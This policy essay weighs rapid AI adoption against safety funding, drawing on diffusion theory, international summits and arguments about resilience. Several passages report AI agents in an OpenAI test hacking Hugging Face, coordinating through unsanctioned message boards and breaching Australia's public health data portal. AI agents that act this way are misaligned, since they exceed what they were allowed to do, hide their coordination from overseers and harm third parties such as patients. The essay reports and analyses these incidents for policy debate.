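# Spreading AI Quickly and Responsibly: How Governments Weigh Adoption Against Safety Funding

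## What it means to spread AI quickly and responsibly

Many governments want firms, hospitals, schools and ministries to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) soon, because they expect it to bring economic growth and better public services. They also want somebody to study the dangers, test for them and build defences. "Responsible rapid diffusion" is a label for attempts to do both at once. It has no settled definition, and people who would accept the label can still disagree about what should go fast and who should pay for the safety work.

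### From a new method to an ordinary practice

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The research that produces a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text itself, is *invention*. *Innovation* is the making of a product that people can use, as when a company uses the model to build a tool that listens to a doctor's consultation and drafts the medical note. One hospital's decision to use the tool is *adoption*. *Diffusion* is the wider social process in which other hospitals follow, medical schools start to teach with the tool, and after some years it becomes unusual for a doctor to type notes by hand.

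The steps in spreading AI take very different amounts of time. A developer can release a better model overnight to every hospital with an internet connection, but each hospital still has to work out who checks the model's drafts, where to store recordings of patients and who is responsible for a wrong dosage.

Sometimes the delay is a good thing. Epic, a medical-records software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to the training data, which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A hospital has that information only after somebody has spotted the disease. Faster adoption would have spread the fault to more wards. A single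 tool that isn't a language model is little evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows that a tool can do well in tests and still not be useful in practice.

### General-purpose technologies and the frontier

Diffusion matters more for some technologies than for others. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Output per hour grew faster while light bulbs were spreading. Once everybody had them, output per hour stayed higher, but light bulbs stopped adding to its growth. The dynamo added to growth for much longer because people kept inventing new uses for the current.

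Economists call technologies like the dynamo *general-purpose technologies*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three features of these technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). Many sectors use them as inputs, they have room to keep improving, and each improvement makes research and development in those sectors more productive, an effect the paper calls "innovational complementarities". In the hospital case, a language model that makes fewer mistakes makes it worthwhile to design the note-taking tool, and then perhaps one that drafts the referral letter. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025) that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) appears to have all three features. They added that the productivity gains may come late, and that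 the full gains depend on policy.

AI's productivity gains may come late, as electricity's did. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, dynamos did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that wants growth from it has to care about training and management in thousands of ordinary organisations, not only about having a famous AI laboratory.

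*Frontier AI* is a separate concept, although its definition also uses the term "general-purpose". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Here "general-purpose" describes a single model that can do many tasks, rather than a technology that reorganises an economy. The models that qualify as frontier AI change as the technology advances, and those that led in 2023 are now far behind, but a hospital's note-taking tool may run well on a model that is two years old.

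### Two kinds of speed

"Faster AI" can mean that laboratories build more capable models sooner, or that people make more use of the models that already exist. A government can speed up one while slowing the other. It could buy note-taking tools for every public hospital while requiring laboratories to pass outside tests before they release their next model. Or it could pay for frontier research while keeping AI out of its courts and clinics. *Pacing the frontier* means deliberately slowing or staging the development of the most capable models, which is a separate question from how quickly hospitals should buy software. Many countries have no frontier laboratory, so the pace of use is most of what they directly control.

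People disagree about how far the speed of AI development can be separated from the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while laboratories develop it, so the pace of invention matters little by itself. An incident in the summer of 2026 is evidence against their view of the risks. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No hospital or firm had to adopt anything for that harm to occur. One incident can't show that most of the risk lies in development, but it does show that slow adoption is not a complete protection. The two speeds are also linked financially, since sales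 of current AI tools help pay for future models.

### What safety resourcing consists of

*Safety resourcing* is the money, staff, computing power and access to models used to find and reduce AI's risks. A government can provide plenty of one and little of another.

Testing bodies are the most visible part of spreading AI responsibly. The UK was the first state to set up an institute for advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers asked it to test advanced models, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its testers would check whether a model could, for example, help with cybercrime or weapons, deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or decide whether a company may release a model.

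Other bodies therefore have to regulate, and their staff are a separate cost. A medicines agency or a data-protection office needs people who can tell whether a note-taking tool works and where the recordings go. Research grants fund work on questions that companies neglect. Computing power lets academics and public testers run large models themselves, but the same public supercomputer can serve both safety research and adoption projects, so spending on it is hard to classify. Governments can also fund defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as repairing weak software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for disease outbreaks. These build *resilience*, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when dangerous capabilities are already widely available.

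Access to models costs little by comparison, but money can't replace it. The UK government observed that in 2023 most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers expected the institute's work to "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer, but they offered no measurements to support that hope.

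### Why the timing is awkward

Laws and public bodies usually change more slowly than the technology they govern. This gap is called the *pacing problem*. For example, a ministry may need two years to agree on rules for note-taking tools, and by then hospitals may be using tools that also propose diagnoses.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a harder problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, a society can steer it easily but doesn't know its effects well enough to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The policy writer Adam Thierer, quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, regards this as the pacing problem restated, but they seem to be different problems. A parliament that could legislate overnight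 would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know what to legislate in the first year of a new technology.

Societies have controlled the risks of some technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that nobody ever can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes cases where control has worked. Some involve new machines with familiar dangers. Countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they were able to because chemists already understood the pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse in advance, but control has worked because a fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, with layers of backup in the equipment and the training. Control has been less successful where the risk depends on how people respond to an invention, or where the invention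 is a diffuse and weakly defined capability.

AI poses both kinds of danger. The note-taking tool brings mostly familiar ones, since hospitals have long dealt with wrong records and leaked data. A frontier model's dangers are closer to the diffuse and weakly defined kind, because even its developers can't list beforehand everything it will be able to do. According to the article, catching up late, as happened with cars, counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. People who disagree about how fast AI should spread very often disagree about whether AI meets that condition.

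Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that the people closest to a technology's development may know its likely consequences early on, when nobody else does. Safety funding can help here. Outside testers with access to a model can make some of that knowledge public sooner, and regulators with enough staff and legal power can keep a technology steerable for longer.

### From Bletchley to the alarm of autumn 2026

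Governments have changed how much weight they give each aim several times in three years, as a series of international summits shows. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Bletchley Declaration also recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules. In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU described innovation, inclusivity and safety as "inter-related goals". The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published, also supports national safety institutes.

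The AI Action Summit was held in Paris in February 2025. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council of the European Union circulated before the meeting, focuses mostly on access, innovation, deployment and sustainability, with a short paragraph on safety near the end. France announced €109 billion of investment, according to Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, objecting that it would slow innovation and did too little about security. Soon afterwards, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

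Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, attributes much, but not all, of this turn to the Trump administration. France had already turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect.

The turn toward adoption went furthest at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The event had also grown, from about 100 participants at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in Delhi (Brookings, 2026). In the Government of India's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed "wide-scale diffusion" of AI uses, and CEPA later put the number of countries at about 91. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the text, though it has a passage on secure and trustworthy AI that offers only voluntary measures.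 These voluntary terms help to explain how the United States, China and Russia could all endorse it.

Some of the drift may reflect which country hosted each summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host largely decides each summit's agenda and that the series has no permanent secretariat.

Alarm returned in early September 2026, this time from outside the summits, when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Other employees of the leading companies also issued warnings. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) describes a week in which the possibility of human extinction dominated world news, and thinks the Hugging Face incident had prepared people to take it seriously. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, supported a coordinated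 slowdown among the leading laboratories. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that competing companies would manage a slowdown.

At the United Nations later that month, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. Aguirre, who runs a campaign group that wants a halt to the most dangerous work, found the week's calls welcome but insufficient. Twenty-two leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, "without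 widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Finland, Canada and Kenya, which had endorsed the Delhi declaration seven months earlier, were among these countries, and they still supported diffusion while adding a demand for testing frontier models.

In Paris on 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also linked adoption with safety. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and described their ambition as laying the foundations for "safe adoption" in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office. The United States and the United Kingdom were not among the first signatories.

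Governments, companies and campaigners hold roughly three positions. Some want AI to spread first, with few rules in advance, and would deal with harms as they appear. Others want it to spread just as widely but want governments to fund defences, testing and expert staff now. A third group would slow the development of the most capable models until safety work catches up, which is compatible with continued adoption of existing AI tools, such as note-taking tools in hospitals.

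## The case for spreading AI first

Supporters of spreading AI first are mainly worried about what a country loses by waiting. Productivity rises only when ordinary firms and public offices use a technology, so a hospital that goes two years without a useful tool has lost something, even if nobody records the loss. Most supporters accept that AI can do harm, but they expect people to discover the harms through use and existing institutions to correct them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the economic argument most fully. He writes about competition between great powers, which is also a motive behind the US AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus initiative.

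### Why use matters more than invention

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that "it matters less which country first introduces a major innovation" than which countries spread it. He thinks the common assumption that a country gains power from a technology by inventing it rests on a misreading of history. On the usual account, leading-sector theory, Britain grew rich in the nineteenth century because it monopolised inventions in one fast-growing industry, cotton textiles. Xi Jinping gave a version of this account in 2018, and American officials have reasoned in much the same way about AI.

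A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, brings gains only once each sector has adapted it to its own work. That takes many competent engineers, many of them in unglamorous places such as food factories. A country therefore needs schools and programmes to train them, which Ding calls *skill infrastructure*. It also needs close links between universities and firms, so that new methods reach the people who could use them. A country with both spreads the technology further than its rivals do, its productivity grows faster for decades, and its stronger economy eventually makes it more powerful. The original invention can come from another country. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from foreign knowledge.

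Ding's first historical case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Its rivals were better at training expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures and taught applied mechanics to a much wider public. British firms then used iron machinery well beyond the cotton mills. The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 in a similar way. American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although they didn't make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 the country had more than twice as much horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Germany had the leading chemists, but American universities trained chemical engineers who applied basic processes in glassmaking, food processing and oil refining.

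Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet Japan never overtook the United States, which is hard to explain with leading-sector theory. Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had the productivity boom of the 1990s, as Drezner, Wei and colleagues recount in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025).

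The Soviet Union could invent new technology but had trouble spreading it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding points out that by 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and that American officials worried because it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. A comparison of nine fields of technology ranked it best at pioneering and worst at getting the results adopted. Its productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, probably in part because of poor diffusion. But a centrally planned economy can also waste resources in other ways, so the slowdown doesn't show how much diffusion alone mattered.

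### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a *diffusion deficit* when it is much better at inventing than at adopting, and he thinks China has one. To measure this, he divided the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation and the strength of links between businesses and universities as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. By this measure, the United States also invents better than it adopts, but its gap is less than half as large as China's.

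Other figures in his testimony support the same conclusion. In 2018 American firms used cloud computing, which most AI tools need, at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. The university count is a rough measure, because one conference paper is little evidence of how well a university teaches or how many engineers it trains.

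The figures are also old, and China has since produced much stronger models, but Ding didn't change his mind. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), he told Wang that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud services after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He predicted a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), early that year. The Wire China (2026) reported in February that China's adoption rates were still well below American ones. Robots and factories may be different. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes a survey with results favourable to China on AI in the physical world. A Chinese lead in factories would matter a good deal for Ding's prediction, because his cases from the first two industrial revolutions are mostly about machinery.

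### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers in the 2025 roundtable, finds Ding persuasive about the past but of little help to a government. Drezner doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replies that researchers have begun to do so by counting how many classes of technology appear among the patents that mention a new technology. AI is an easier case than most, since OECD economists already find that generative AI appears to have the usual features of a general-purpose technology. But a government that knows a technology is general-purpose still doesn't know how large the gains will be or when they will arrive.

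Drezner also worries that if the gains take decades, few politicians will pay for them, and he says the theory leaves out who wins and who loses in the meantime. Ding partly agrees, saying that diffusion benefits a great many people in small amounts, whereas support for one leading industry benefits a narrower group. He suggests that decentralised education systems might respond better. He also cites the training programmes in the US CHIPS and Science Act as a long-term investment that politicians did make, though it counts only if the government carries it out in full.

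Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask what distinguishes good skill infrastructure from bad. Without an answer in advance, a historian can only look at which countries succeeded and conclude that their training must have been good, which is circular. Ding concedes that he has no precise specification. The form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and he thinks the only constant is the function of broadening and systematising the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. That doesn't remove the circularity, but the book's statistical chapter helps somewhat because it tests the link between software engineering skills and the spread of computers across many countries, not only those known for succeeding.

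Wei and Solingen also wonder whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers faster and could drive its own spread. If AI agents can do much of the work of fitting AI to a factory or a clinic, a country needs fewer ordinary engineers. That would threaten Ding's argument, which depends entirely on those engineers.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure to catch up with the United States: Japan had about a third as many people. Ding answers that it had about half as many, and that its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, with output per person peaking at around 85% of the American level. China's economy is now about 65% of the size of America's, so Japan was a serious contender. Ding's reply does not rebut Kang's further suggestion that Japan stagnated because its politicians avoided economic reform, which is an alternative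 explanation to slow diffusion.

### From wider use to lighter rules

Ding's theory does not require governments to put off safety work. He mostly recommends policies for training and advice: more money for community colleges, centres where firms can test new methods, and field services that send specialists to small manufacturers. In his Senate testimony, he also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and said claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". In his interview with Wang, he favoured cooperation between American and Chinese scientists on AI safety.

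Jordan Schneider, founder of the ChinaTalk podcast, and Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the case for lighter rules in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*. They wrote that "diffusion, not development, is the bottleneck for success," and argued that the United States couldn't rely on having the best models for long. Researchers change employers, spies steal models, and open-source developers publish methods that anybody can copy. Dario Amodei had admitted that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from a state that made stealing them its top priority. American chips offered little more security, since Chinese firms could smuggle them, rent computing power abroad or eventually make their own. If a lead is temporary, a country should use AI as much as it can while others catch up.

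Schneider and Mittelsteadt's essay came out on 19 September 2023, the same day as Ding's testimony, and they disagreed with Ding about the frontier. Ding expected the American lead to last and thought Chinese language models were years behind. Schneider and Mittelsteadt have turned out to be closer to the truth. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, reports that the Chinese model Kimi can compete with leading American models on benchmarks and that some leading Silicon Valley companies use Alibaba's Qwen. But the same leakage also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, so it is a reason to build defences as well as to adopt AI.

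Schneider and Mittelsteadt think regulators should first do no harm. They want the government to map which existing laws apply to AI and remove needless ones. For medical software that changes every month, they prefer approving the maker to reviewing each version of the product. They oppose licences for AI, which they think would raise prices and keep competitors out. They cite China as an example of unexpectedly light regulation, because its regulators dropped a draft requirement that all AI output be "true and accurate". China isn't a very good example, because it also has registration and censorship requirements and quietly supervises AI laboratories, as the economist Martin Chorzempa discusses in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026).

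The same essay also recommends that the government invest in AI safety. The authors cite a poll in which 86% of American voters thought AI could cause a catastrophe and 72% wanted to slow it down, and they fear that these views will lead to bad laws. So they recommend disclosure about training data, better protection for critical infrastructure, research on detecting AI-made content, and perhaps help for workers whom AI displaces. They see safety spending partly as a way to keep the public willing to adopt AI. A government that followed only this reasoning would spend most on the dangers voters already fear, and might leave serious but obscure dangers unfunded.

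Mittelsteadt makes the case for using AI in the civil service in the Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, a comment on draft White House guidance about federal agencies' use of AI. He argues that officials can understand the benefits only through direct experience, and that today's junior staff will make tomorrow's decisions. If agencies hold back, he warns, interest will fade and later projects will fail. Precautions therefore mean giving up some benefits. An agency that relies on human translators, for instance, can't offer immediate translation to everyone who needs it, and in such a case "delaying or blocking AI application may indeed be the irresponsible option". The draft guidance listed eight minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Mittelsteadt isn't sure they would be burdensome, but he urges the White House to err on the side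 of flexibility.

He would also have agencies measure how deeply their staff use AI, including whether a system is going unused and whether people rely on it too much. That would be useful because users notice some faults more easily than others. An official who speaks only English can see that machine translation is quick, but not that it has garbled an applicant's answer. Doctors who used Epic's sepsis tool could hardly overlook its false alerts, but missed cases set off no alert, so somebody had to find them by comparing the tool's predictions with what later happened to the patients.

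### Castro's case against a slowdown

The warnings of September 2026 made rapid adoption harder to defend. Evan Hubinger, Jacob Coxon's former colleague at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everybody within a decade at more than 10%. Daniel Castro replied on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He argues that there is no record from which to calculate the odds, because no AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity. To do so, he says, a system would have to become vastly more capable, then acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and finally overcome any remaining obstacles. "A frightening scenario is not evidence that the scenario is likely," he writes, recalling earlier fears that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world or that the Large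 Hadron Collider would create a black hole.

Castro is right that nobody can derive the 10% figure from data, but the lack of data is just as much of a problem for anyone confident that the risk is tiny. If each of his five steps has a 63% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is about 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure, and nobody knows whether 63% is too high or too low. The collider is also a poor comparison, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have struck the Earth for billions of years, and there is no such natural test for AI.

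He also argues that more capable AI isn't necessarily more dangerous. A more capable system may be better at following constraints and noticing attacks, and it gives researchers better tools for finding weaknesses in software and in other models. Holding AI back would limit these tools as well as some risks.

Castro wants governments and companies to do safety work. He supports tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment of models, cybersecurity and monitoring. He also supports research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). He thinks a coordinated national programme to use AI in cyber defence is needed because of the hacking abilities of current models. On binding rules, ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises his preference for incident monitoring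 and audits of high-risk systems over bans. The Center for Data Innovation has also urged policymakers to fund more pilot projects, arguing that few of the AI bills in Congress and the states would speed up adoption. Castro's position is close to that of people who want to pay for defences now, but he disagrees with those who would hold back the most capable models until the research has caught up.

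### When somebody else bears the harm

A firm that adopts a faulty tool often suffers the consequences itself, so it has good reason to choose carefully. It has less reason when the harm falls on others. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through unsanctioned message boards, and how another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. Australian patients had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. Workers can be in a similar position when an employer replaces them with software. Singer warns that China's push for rapid diffusion could bring both enormous growth and social unrest.

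Liability law is one possible remedy. If people and companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to take care beforehand, and no regulator has to predict the harm. This works best when the loss is moderate and the victim can show who caused it. A patient who receives a wrong dosage may have trouble showing whether the hospital, the company that made the tool or the developer of the underlying model was at fault. And no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the greatest harms.

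Existing rules also cover a good deal. Omaar and Castro (2024) argue in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* that some concerns about AI need immediate regulation, but only a few need regulation written specifically for AI. That seems right for the familiar dangers of a hospital's note-taking tool. It is less convincing for an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test, because laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to break in. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the United States also has voluntary guidelines and agreements under which CAISI tests frontier models before launch. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and the people its models might harm are not parties to it.

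Supporters of rapid adoption also trust people to correct mistakes after the fact. The Cato Institute (2026) saw the Hugging Face attack as a lesson in building better test environments, not a reason to pause development. It argued that defenders need access to the strongest models because attackers can make up for a weaker one with more labour. But people can't correct mistakes they don't know about. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute thinks unclear law may be partly to blame. The incident monitoring that Castro favours would help, but probably only if companies had a clear legal duty to report.

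Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, considers restrictions added after a failure insufficient, and cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Some of that rise may come from more people using AI and more people recording incidents, so it doesn't show that each use of AI is becoming more dangerous. Wray's objection doesn't depend on the count, however. A hospital can switch off a bad note-taking tool in an afternoon, but it can't make its patients' records private again once an intruder has copied them.

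## The case for spreading AI while building defences and public capacity

If nobody can make stolen medical records private again, somebody has to protect them before the theft. Supporters of a middle position want governments to pay for that kind of protection now, and for officials who understand AI, while firms and hospitals go on adopting it. Different authors defend different parts of the position. Combined, their argument runs roughly as follows:

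1. Wide use of AI will bring large benefits, and delay means losing some of them.
2. Dangerous capabilities will spread too. Restrictions on models can postpone this but can't prevent it.
3. Society can reduce the harm that people do with a capability after it has spread.
4. Companies won't build enough of the necessary defences unless governments pay for them.
5. Defences and competent public bodies take years to build, and nobody knows when a country will need them.
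6. Building them places little burden on the people who develop and adopt AI.

Governments should therefore let AI spread, fund defences and public expertise now, and wait for good evidence before restricting developers more heavily.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capabilities will spread and that society can cope when they do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue the same in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and work out what coping involves. The point about companies comes mostly from *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that public bodies take years to build and that preparing them places very little burden on developers. All of these authors expect AI to bring large benefits, though Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*,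 a paper for the research organisation RAND, would count only the benefits that remain after subtracting the damage.

These authors disagree about how powerful AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic effects to take decades, whereas Winter and Bullock start from a real possibility that within ten years there will be AI that can change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People with these different forecasts still recommend similar policies, which counts in favour of the position. But anyone who rejects an author's forecast may also have to reject that author's reasons for a premise.

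### Why a single chokepoint is brittle

*Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. A government might control chip exports, require a licence to build or distribute advanced models, or ban *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits won't last, partly because developers publish their methods, as Schneider and Mittelsteadt also pointed out. Training a leading model costs little for a state, and the cost keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 needed at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. To control every model above a fixed level of capability, a regulator would have to supervise more and smaller developers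 every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation is brittle, because everything depends on one barrier. Suppose a hospital's main protection against skilled hackers is that they can't get a capable model. If a thief copies the model, or somebody finds a cheaper way to train one, the hackers become stronger while the hospital's defences stay as weak as before. Restrictions can also create new weaknesses. If only a few companies may build models, thousands of products will depend on those few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against every product built on it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access to models that safety research needs.

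Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the alternative. They distinguish a shock from the harm it may or may not cause. The theft of an AI model is a shock, for example, but it harms a hospital only if the thief also finds a way into the hospital's computers. A resilient society makes such break-ins less likely and recovers from them faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects society broadly, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge through research funding, transparency rules and technical staff in government. The third provides direct defences, such as early-warning systems, duties to report accidents and incentives for defenders to use AI. They think these three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be, but that the fourth, which includes open model releases and competition among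 several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology and could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the policies in this last group cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone could therefore accept most of the case for resilience and still oppose open-weight releases.

History doesn't entirely support pessimism about restrictions. Fist and colleagues point out that most studies between 1949 and 1964 thought the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have them by the end of 1964, but only France and China acquired them in those four years, so imperfect restrictions evidently helped a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that they see no equivalent physical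 bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips look like a partial one. Fist and colleagues support export controls on them, while admitting that the controls can't preserve an American lead forever. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure, but think they do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a government could do with a delay of a few months.

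### Thompson's objection

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called their original work one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI. He agreed that normal technologies can create bubbles, destroy some jobs and go through years of unsafe use before regulators catch up. He thought average economic growth and unemployment under 5 percent fitted their account so far. But he asked what would follow if they were wrong. He noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI that builds better AI by 2028 at 60 percent, whereas cars never turned themselves into something more powerful. According to their reply, Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, and that this could justify "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products".

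Kapoor and Narayanan began by separating two arguments that readers had treated as one. They think AI will change jobs slowly because firms have to reorganise to use it. Attackers don't have to reorganise, so slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse. Their confidence about handling misuse rests instead on the claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

They then describe the features that make a government measure extraordinary. It may restrict an activity because officials anticipate a harm, without evidence that the harm has occurred. It may fall on people who aren't directly responsible, as when a company can't sell a tool because a criminal might misuse it. It may also bypass the legislature, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, a rule about how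 a company runs its own AI agents is fairly ordinary, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the company is directly responsible and the harm has already happened.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical cases are about governments that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials later lifted these limits, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge cases on the other side, such as Americans accepting more FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

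Proponents cite automated tools for finding security flaws as evidence that defenders can keep up. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. The transition was rough, though, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The older tools also mostly helped people who already knew what to do with a flaw, while an AI agent that carries out the whole attack removes that requirement. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and that attackers might gain the advantage.

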